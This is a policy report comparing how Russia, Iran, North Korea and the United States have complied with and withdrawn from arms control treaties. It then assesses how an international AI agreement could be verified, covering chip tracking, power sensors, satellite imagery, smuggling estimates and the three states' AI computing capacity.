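Koch and colleagues have no doubt that authoritarian governments comply less with arms control obligations, because they are secretive, answer to nobody and have little respect for law. They asked the same twelve questions about Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's conduct after the 1991 Gulf War and North Korea's nuclear violations.

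The study's sponsors and reviewers have a point of view. The National Institute for Public Policy, which is sceptical of arms control, published it, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the research. Robert Joseph, one of the study's two senior reviewers, was a White House official when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whose value to American security the study questions.

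A more basic problem is that all four of the study's cases involve cheating, so it does not compare how often autocracies and democracies comply. Suppose autocracies break 10 of 100 agreements and democracies break 5 of 50. The two groups would be equally reliable, but a researcher who looked only at the broken agreements would find that autocracies broke two-thirds of them. One of the study's four violators, Weimar Germany, was also a democracy for most of the period.

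Research comparing democracies and non-democracies as military allies has produced conflicting results. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Brett Ashley Leeds, 2003) examined alliances formed between 1816 and 1944 and found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon their partners when war came, as were major powers, whatever their form of government. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch, 2004) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about democracies, arguing that changing majorities make their promises less durable. The American exit from the JCPOA after a change of president fits this argument well.

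The study by Koch and colleagues is more persuasive on how strongly each side cares about the outcome. In three of its cases, the violator cared more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. The exception was a Soviet radar that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rules on radar locations. The Soviet leadership expected the Americans to detect it but thought the reaction would be bearable. The United States demanded its removal for more than six years, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government eventually gave way. Koch and colleagues doubt that the demand would have lasted if America's allies had also been parties to the treaty, because the allies did not take the violation very seriously. A global AI agreement would have many more members whose resolve could weaken.

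### The United States as a comparison

No study has measured whether Russia, Iran and North Korea leave or violate arms control agreements more often than other states with similar commitments. The best alternative is a simple list of withdrawals and violations. The United States is the obvious comparison because it belonged to most of the same agreements. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) observes in *After Exit* that the United States has regularly ended its commitments to multilateral institutions, even though it was a main promoter of the international order they support.

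| State | Agreements left since 2000 | Suspended or cut back | Main accusations of secret violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (2002), JCPOA (2018), INF (2019), Open Skies (2020) | European conventional forces treaty (2023) | None comparable, though Russia disputed its missile defence launchers |
| Russia | Open Skies (2021), European conventional forces treaty (2023) | INF (2019), New START and test-ban ratification (2023) | INF missile, very small nuclear tests, nerve agents |
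| Iran | None | JCPOA limits (from 2019) | Undeclared nuclear material and sites |
| North Korea | NPT (2003) | Plutonium freeze (2002) | Undeclared plutonium, uranium enrichment |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, saying the United States needed protection from terrorists and "rogue states". Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had not entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

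The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia denied breaking the treaty and left a year later, after the remaining members would not guarantee to keep flight data from the United States.

The "revisionist" states have withdrawn from no more agreements than the United States has. Governments that support the existing order also withdraw when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

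The evidence of secret violations by Russia, Iran and North Korea is much stronger than any known evidence against the United States, even allowing for American intelligence agencies being the source of many of the accusations. But states friendly to the United States have also broken the rules. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated some plutonium in the 1980s. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were small, but its alliance with the United States probably also helped.

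A negotiator might therefore worry mainly that the United States will withdraw from an agreement openly after an election, and that Russia, Iran and North Korea will violate it in secret. A longer notice period would help somewhat with withdrawal but would not address secret violations.

### Agreements that Russia kept

People study the INF Treaty and the Agreed Framework because they ended badly. Agreements that work attract less attention, so any list of famous cases makes arms control, and Russia in particular, look worse than the full record would.

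The purchase of Russian weapons uranium is probably the best counter-example. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its warheads, equivalent to about 20,000 bombs, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Deliveries continued until December 2013, and for much of that time the fuel generated about a tenth of American electricity. Each country's monitors could visit the other's plants. When a payment dispute disrupted deliveries in the late 1990s, the two governments settled it.

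In a similar agreement on plutonium in 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes from their weapons programmes. Disposal was expensive for Russia and brought in little income. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, citing hostile American actions and a change in the American disposal method. The contrast with the uranium deal suggests that regular payment helped to keep that deal going, although relations were also much better for most of its life.

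Russia also kept its main commitments under START I. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the Obama administration continued to certify Russian compliance with New START even while accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty. This supports Downs and Jones's idea that a state can have separate reputations for different agreements, even when both concern nuclear-capable missiles.

Russia's record on chemical weapons shows how mixed compliance with a single treaty can be. In September 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. If Britain is right, Russia destroyed the world's largest declared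 chemical arsenal under inspection while keeping a small undeclared capability that the inspections were not designed to find.

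## Technical studies: whether limits on AI could be checked

As with Russia's chemical weapons, inspectors under an AI agreement would have to check both what a state had declared and what it had not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what each task involves. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the computers produced the models and outputs their operator reports, and that those models meet the agreement's requirements. For undeclared work, they must confirm that the operator's account covers everything its known data centres did, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

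Supply controls require little verification, because suppliers only have to know where their chips went. Limits on development require much more: a count of each state's chips, a record of how much computing they did, and a search for undeclared chips. Rules on use require evidence of why people ran a model, which is much harder to observe than a chip.

### Uranium, chips and models

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains that nuclear inspectors check a state's declaration by measuring the material on site. They can weigh uranium, and a few particles wiped from a wall show how highly it was enriched.

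Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which was legal and looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says inspectors used a detector that picked up the missiles' different neutron emissions, and argues that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can study the inside of a model, but no method yet gives evidence of future harm that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

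Chips are more like uranium than models are, because they are physical objects that people can count. They also come from very few factories. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print their finest features. In this respect, chips should be easier to track than uranium, which is mined in many countries.

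Once a chip is in use, though, inspectors can learn much less from it than from uranium. A chip that spent last month training a prohibited model looks the same as one that spent it forecasting the weather, and the operator can erase its memory. A chip also contains nothing that decays at a known rate, as plutonium does, which is how inspectors discovered in 1992 that North Korea's declaration was false.

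The model itself is even harder to control. It consists of numbers, called weights, and a model with a trillion of them can fit on a portable drive. Nuclear accounting works partly because material taken from a store is missing from it. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors who found a forbidden model could not know how many copies existed. Most proposals therefore count chips and computing instead of models.

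### Counting chips and accounting for their work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three things governments might want to check: where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a safety test was run on the right model.

To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unseen. This could start almost at once. A more technical method is to time each chip's replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. But the chip would have to sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection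 against tampering before this would work.

They would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly train one model across several small sites, so the absence of a huge building is weaker evidence than it used to be that no secret training is taking place.

To show that known chips are not doing a large training run, an operator would keep a record of everything the chips did. Some of the chips' time will always be hard to account for, so the operator would have to show that this time was too little for a run above the limit. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

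Suppose a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In a 30-day month, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 6.9 million of these, 300,000 are unaccounted for. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is realistic for training, the chips could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than half the cap. But with the same gap every month, the total would pass the cap in the third month. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the gaps over time, much as they would with successive training runs of the same model.

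Inspectors could test the operator's account by repeating a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. An agreement could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast connections inside it and only slow ones to the outside. It could still run a model that answers text questions, but it could not easily exchange the much larger updates that training requires with other groups. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to see the cabling.

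Checking a safety test means confirming that the tested model is the one the state uses. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that could run only code both sides had approved and confirm that the weights matched. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state. They also point out that the tests still measure many important properties poorly.

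### Which checks a state can stop

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap a data centre's network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so if one failed, the others would still work. The proposal draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and it covers only rules on very large projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for several months.

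The table sorts these layers and a few other checks by whether the inspected state can end them. North Korea, Iran and Russia have all shut inspectors out at some point.

| Check | What it could detect | Readiness | Can the host state stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips missing from, or added to, a declared site | Could start now | Yes |
| Network taps | Data that does not match the declared work | Designs and early tests | Yes |
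| Power sensors | Undeclared training on known chips | Small laboratory trials | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in the state's account | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear | Yes |
| Features inside chips | Where a chip is and what it ran | Not yet secure enough | Partly, by tampering or disconnecting |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear | Partly, by intimidating staff |
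| Chip sales records | Chips that a state failed to declare | Usable now, with large gaps | No, if the suppliers cooperate |
| Satellite images | Large data centres, above all during construction | In use | No |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use, but effectiveness is unclear | No |

The checks that would reveal most about how a state uses its chips are nearly all ones it can end.

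Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Secrets can get out of closed states, as when an exile group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002. But a North Korean engineer who reported a violation would be in grave danger, and other governments could offer very little protection.

### Trials of network taps and power sensors

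A network tap is a device on a data centre's cables that records what passes through. This traffic contains trade secrets, private messages and perhaps military work. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to check it without revealing it to the inspecting state. The tap turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The inspecting state receives only the codes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspecting state picks some codes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers, which repeats the work and reports only whether the results agree.

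With random sampling, an inspecting state can check a small share of jobs and still be likely to detect large-scale falsification. If it checks one job in a thousand, an operator who falsifies 1,000 jobs has about a 63 per cent chance of getting caught, and one who falsifies 5,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance. The ten missile inspections a year under New START gave much less coverage.

The scheme requires the repeated work to give the same answer, but AI chips round off numbers as they calculate, and differences in the order of operations can change the result slightly. Auditors have therefore had to accept approximate matches, which leaves a cheating operator some room to hide things. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested two common programs for running language models and found that a checker can reproduce their output exactly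 if the operator records enough about the original setup and the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya also reproduced the results of one Nvidia chip on other types of Nvidia chip. When the output can be reproduced exactly, the rounding errors reveal which hardware and software did the work. The experiments covered running finished models, not training them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but would not directly prevent the work. The design also relies on guards or other sensors to find any secret transmitter.

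Inspectors could also order an operator to erase a machine's memory and prove it, so that no forbidden model remains between checks. The engineering company Amodo Design tried this in *Memory Wipes* and found that erasing a GB200, a powerful recent Nvidia system, takes about 24 hours, mainly because the disks are slow. It estimated that erasure would take 43 minutes if inspectors ignored the disks. Taking a machine out of service for a full day would be a major drawback if checks were frequent.

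*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a power sensor could detect hidden AI training. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only what permitted work looked like, which was answering questions and sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden in one day's permitted work, typically within three seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

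Two earlier studies used examples to build software that recognises AI training. Kimpson reports that they reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43 per cent against some disguises that were not in the examples. Building software to recognise permitted work instead seems better, since inspectors do not have to guess how a state might cheat.

This trial was much smaller and easier than verifying a treaty would be, though. It used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat this detector. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, and inspectors could ignore alarms that did not affect many chips at once, but somebody would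 have to test this at scale.

The sensor also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work, made at the start. Kimpson found that a faulty or corrupted recording could leave the sensor unable to detect training, without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, so the host would need to cooperate at the start even if the sensor works by itself afterwards.

### After the inspectors leave

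Satellites can photograph data centers without permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Images at 50 cm resolution or better can show the main halls, rows of backup generators, electrical substations and cooling towers with large round fans. Repeated images can show whether a company is building as fast as it says, and the two cases revealed some discrepancies.

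Satellite images cannot show the chips, however, and the study dealt with very large sites, of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW). It cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside or how much power they use. A rough estimate of a site's size may be enough for inspectors to decide where to look, but it cannot show that a state is under a cap.

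Koopmanschap and Barten give the most useful estimate of how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to miss it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Their main evidence is an AI researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that.

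The next table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need to exceed a low or a high cap, again assuming it runs at 40 per cent of full speed without breakdowns. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the cap at 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's cap.

| H100-equivalents | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
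|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | About 80 years |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 10 months |

Satellites alone could not enforce the lower cap, because a site they would probably miss could exceed it in a month. They would be far more useful for enforcing the higher cap. But as algorithms improved, negotiators would have to lower that cap, and satellites would need to find smaller sites. The draft treaty would already monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold several hundred times below the size of the sites satellites can find reliably.

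One way to stop the cap from falling is to restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a restriction, some aimed at covert projects. But research is harder to watch than training because much of it needs fewer chips.

These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

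Other remote methods are of limited help. A data centre draws electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night, a pattern that stands out in a power company's records, but the company has to share them. Aircraft can observe more than satellites, but they need permission to fly over. The draft treaty points instead to transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

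*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers the extreme case of a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would use 150 to 200 MW, all of which would become heat, but the paper calculates that the sea would usually disperse it before satellites could detect it at the surface. The hum of the site's electrical transformers would carry perhaps 5 to 20 km, so a listening device would generally have to be inside the host state's territorial waters to pick it up.

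Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay heavy power cables, and few shipyards can build the hulls. Repairs would attract attention too. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more probably use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, which would be easier to build in secret, though perhaps easier to find afterwards. If they are right, monitoring construction matters more than monitoring heat, and it has to begin before an agreement takes effect.

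Sales records are the other check that does not depend on the host. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though still a very high one.

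The best evidence of what sales records miss comes from China, which the United States has barred from buying the most advanced chips since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all China's computing power. Epoch AI first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing abroad and allowed for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It then estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling nobody has noticed.

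Russia, Iran and North Korea have far less computing power than China and would not need to smuggle on that scale to matter. A shipment of 10,000 chips would be under 2 per cent of Epoch AI's middle estimate. However, American export controls never included a register that tracked every chip from the factory. A supply control with such a register should lose fewer new chips, though it could not recover those already missing.

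Intelligence agencies would have to fill many of these gaps, as they did when they discovered Iran's plant at Fordow and Russia's 9M729 missile. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other state's help. The agencies' findings would be hard to share, as the United States learned when it accused Russia over the missile.

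### Why rules on use are hardest to check

Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The chips, the model and the power consumption may all match what the state declared, so inspectors would have to examine what people asked the model and what it answered. An army would be very unlikely to allow that in a command centre, even through a sealed computer.

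Small AI systems would also be harder for inspectors to detect. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for thousands of chips running for months, but software that recommends targets might run on a single server, which satellites cannot see.

A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions adds a further problem, because inspectors would have to verify what a person was thinking. They might learn from a complete log that an officer approved a strike four seconds after the software proposed it, but not whether the officer had thought about it or simply pressed the button. Inspectors could check that a launch procedure requires human approval and watch an exercise, but a state could use a different procedure in a war.

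Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control on military AI, and mention confidence-building measures as an alternative. These rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Governments could explain their rules to one another and report accidents, for example. This would reduce misunderstandings between states that want to avoid them, but would not catch a state that was lying.

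### Access instead of technology

Nobody in this debate claims the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they review still need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around checks built into chips or placed beside them until researchers have done much more work on them. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips.

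The main answer to the sceptics in these studies is that physical access can often replace missing technology. Where a sensor cannot yet tell permitted work from forbidden work, inspectors can stay on site, as American inspectors did for thirteen years at the Votkinsk missile factory. Koopmanschap and Barten write that, as a last resort, the operator can switch the chips off and inspectors can confirm that they stay off.

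This is technically convincing, since inspectors need no new science to see that a data centre has no power. But Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave questions of law and sovereignty aside. The approach also depends on inspectors having access, which broke down in Iran after 2021. An agreement that relies on access instead of new technology can start sooner, but it will have fewer ways to check compliance when inspectors have to leave.

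More access also exposes more secrets. Baker and colleagues accept that careless verification could leak models and data. Cankaya tries to prevent this with a system that assumes each side will distrust every chip it did not make itself. Several simple devices from different makers would check one another's results, and guards and cameras would watch the equipment. Nobody has yet tested the whole system against a determined attacker.

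Even a system that kept every secret would sometimes produce a mismatch, which can come from a software fault, a cosmic ray or cheating. Cankaya thinks the parties need to agree on a series of steps for finding the cause. Without those steps, a state that cheated could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or the inspecting state could treat every malfunction as a violation.

Chips that need a regularly renewed licence could discourage a state from expelling inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten list this among existing proposals. If a state shut the inspectors out, its licences would run out and its chips would stop working, whereas Iran's centrifuges kept spinning after the IAEA lost its extra access. The scheme would work only if the host could not break the licence lock, which current chips cannot guarantee, and if it accepted that foreigners could turn off its computers. Older chips without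 the lock would go on working.

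## Current capacity: what the three states could build and what they could be offered

Inspecting Russia, Iran and North Korea would be worthwhile only if they could build something that an agreement forbids. All three have very little AI computing power compared with the United States or China, but Russia already has enough to build something that the strictest proposed limit would forbid.

### Russia's chips

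Josh You (2026) estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the world's AI computing power in May 2026 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. Its figures imply a little under 5 per cent for the European Union. That leaves roughly 5 per cent for everyone else, including Japan, Britain and the Gulf states as well as Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is only a rough upper limit on the three states' combined share, because the dataset covers just 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and smuggled chips are less likely than most to appear in it.

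The best-documented Russian supercomputer is Chervonenkis, which belongs to the internet company Yandex. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of supercomputers, put it 101st in June. It has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, equivalent to about 500 H100s, or 0.0025 per cent of the world total. Companies don't have to enter the ranking, so Russia may have larger clusters. But iFeng's *消失的大国* (2026) notes that the leading supercomputers of Yandex and Sber, the state-owned bank that leads Russia's AI effort, date from before the heavy sanctions of 2022.

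Since then Russia has bought chips through intermediaries. Wccftech's *Russia is getting access to NVIDIA high-end AI chips* summarises a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia. Each server holds eight chips, so if all the chips were H100s, Russia gained about 8,900 of them, or 0.04 per cent of the present world total.

The Ukrainian think tank Kontur gives a much higher figure in *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, which says about $4 billion of export-controlled chips have reached Russia since 2022. Most were probably ordinary chips for weapons and other equipment. Even if Russia had spent all the money on H100s at $30,000 each, it would have about 130,000, under 1 per cent of the world total. Russia's share is probably well below that, but the evidence is too patchy for a precise figure.

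Sanctions have clearly hurt Russia's access to AI chips. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis of trade data, republished by To Vima as *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, found that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84 per cent below their pre-war level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 per cent of the 2024 imports, up from 22 per cent in 2021. Kontur reports that smuggled electronics cost about twice the pre-war price.

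Russia cannot make its own AI chips. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* explains that Russian companies designed processors but had them made in Taiwan, which stopped supplying them in 2022. Chinese factories have refused the work because they fear American sanctions. According to the trade publication CNews, a Russian government working group proposed in October 2026 that sensitive state systems be allowed to use foreign AI chips because Russian ones were not available.

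China also has few chips to spare. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in May that he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips. But Sber is competing for them with China's own internet giants, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

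### Russian models and Chinese foundations

Yandex and Sber offer their own models, and Russians use them widely, but these models are well behind the leading ones. In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models.

Many Russian products build on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. T-Bank, a large private bank, made its T-Pro models by training Alibaba's Qwen further on Russian text. The bank estimates that this saves up to 90 per cent of the cost of training a model from scratch, according to the Russia Program.

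Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models handled 54 per cent of the text processed on the company's platform for business customers in the first half of 2026. Qwen handled 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5 per cent. Even the 54 per cent figure may overstate Russia's independence, because some Yandex models are reportedly built on Chinese ones.

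The Russia Program goes further and says that Russian companies can adapt large models but cannot train them from scratch. This seems too strong. According to Yandex, it trained YandexGPT 5 Lite, a model of 2025 with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used roughly

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations.

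That is just under the 10^24 cap in the draft treaty of 2025. Sber says it also trained its far larger GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch. That model uses about 36 billion parameters per token, so its training would have passed the cap after about 4.6 trillion tokens, less than a third of the number Yandex used for its small model. If Sber's account is right, Russia has very probably carried out a training run that the draft treaty would ban.

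### Iran and North Korea

This report has not examined trade data for Iran or North Korea, so its only estimate of their chip stocks is the rough ceiling above.

Iran adapts foreign models much as Russia does. Part AI, an Iranian company, built its Persian-language model Dorna on Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign competitors out. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, says that members of the elite then seized the successful companies, and many entrepreneurs gave up. If so, Iran's weakness in AI comes from more than a lack of chips, and lifting sanctions would fix only part of it.

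Iran and North Korea also use foreign models over the internet. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian hackers were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed groups it tracked. North Korean groups used it too, partly to write job applications for North Koreans seeking remote work at foreign companies under false identities.

KCSI's *If you can't beat them, steal* observes that once somebody has trained a model, others can access it remotely or run it on far less sophisticated hardware. A state may therefore be able to use models it lacks the chips to train, so its own chip stock is a fair guide only to what it can train.

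### Whether an agreement needs them

A development limit with a high cap could work at first without the three states. The 8,900 H100s that India allegedly supplied to Russia would need about nine years to reach 10^27 operations, assuming as before that they run at 40 per cent of full speed. Chris Miller's *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent* calls Russia a "bit player" despite its smuggled chips. Kirill Chernovol, quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly*, is more hopeful but still places Russia only among the secondary AI powers.

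Russia's dependence on China strengthens this argument. If China joined a development limit, its companies would presumably stop releasing models above the cap, and Russian companies, which now adapt Chinese models, would no longer get better ones. The leaders have also been extending their lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance of the largest machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025.

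The opposing argument is that the computing power needed for any given capability falls quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

In a 100-day run, 8,900 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly 1/32 of 10^27. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved five times, Russia could train a model as capable as today's 10^27-operation models without acquiring more chips. That would take 40 months at the central estimate, with a range of about two years to nearly six.

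Progress in a country like Russia may be slower than the estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the improvement appears only at large scale, so developers with few chips gain less from it. The draft treaty's ban on some kinds of research would slow progress further. But Russia would probably buy more chips in those years, since demand is growing. *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (IntelliNews) reports that Russian use of rented AI chips grew about sixfold in the year to mid-2026.

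In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed models, and in October 2025 it put the average lag at around three months. The two estimates used different methods, so they are not strictly comparable, but it is fairly clear that the gap has narrowed.

Open-weight models also complicate the proposal to count the computing that went into a model's predecessors. Alibaba trained the Qwen 3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the version with 32 billion parameters took about 7 × 10^24 operations. A Russian company that adapts it starts with a model whose training already used about seven times the computing the draft treaty allows. An agreement would have to either ban further training of models already in circulation, which would be very hard to check, or accept them as a starting point for new models.

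If the cap is high, the first argument is more convincing for the next two or three years, and the second is more convincing after that. A successful limit would make the problem arrive sooner, because the leaders would stop pulling ahead while everyone else kept improving. With a cap as low as 10^24, Russia would have to take part from the start.

Supply controls require cooperation from the countries that chips pass through, above all China, but not from Russia, Iran or North Korea. They work better for chips than for models, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

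The three states' participation matters most for rules on how AI is used. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so a rule about who decides to launch such weapons would be badly incomplete without both countries, however few AI chips they own. The same is true of a rule on weapons that choose their own targets. Kontur identified 34 Russian developers of AI for drones, ground robots and other weapons. It knows of no fully autonomous Russian drone, but several types already recognise targets by themselves, and the chips that do this are far too small for a cap on training to affect.

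### What others could offer

Proposals to reward states for joining an AI agreement mostly involve access to the technology, as in O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries whose rules meet a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to sell AI inputs to uncertified countries or to buy products made with those countries' AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses sharing computing power, access to finished models, or the money made from AI.

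None of these schemes was designed specifically for Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Russia Program does propose that the United States release open-weight models for civilian developers in Russia and promise predictable access. But the proposal is meant to preserve American influence, and Russia would not have to accept any limits in return.

| State | What it lacks | What others could supply | Main obstacle |
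|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Advanced chips and the engineers who left | Chips, cloud computing, sanctions relief | The war in Ukraine, and military use of the chips |
| Iran | Chips, normal trade and safety from attack | Sanctions relief, chips, security assurances | Distrust after the American exit from the JCPOA and two wars |
| North Korea | Legal access to modern electronics | Hosted models, chips, some form of recognition | UN sanctions, and Kim's demand for nuclear status |

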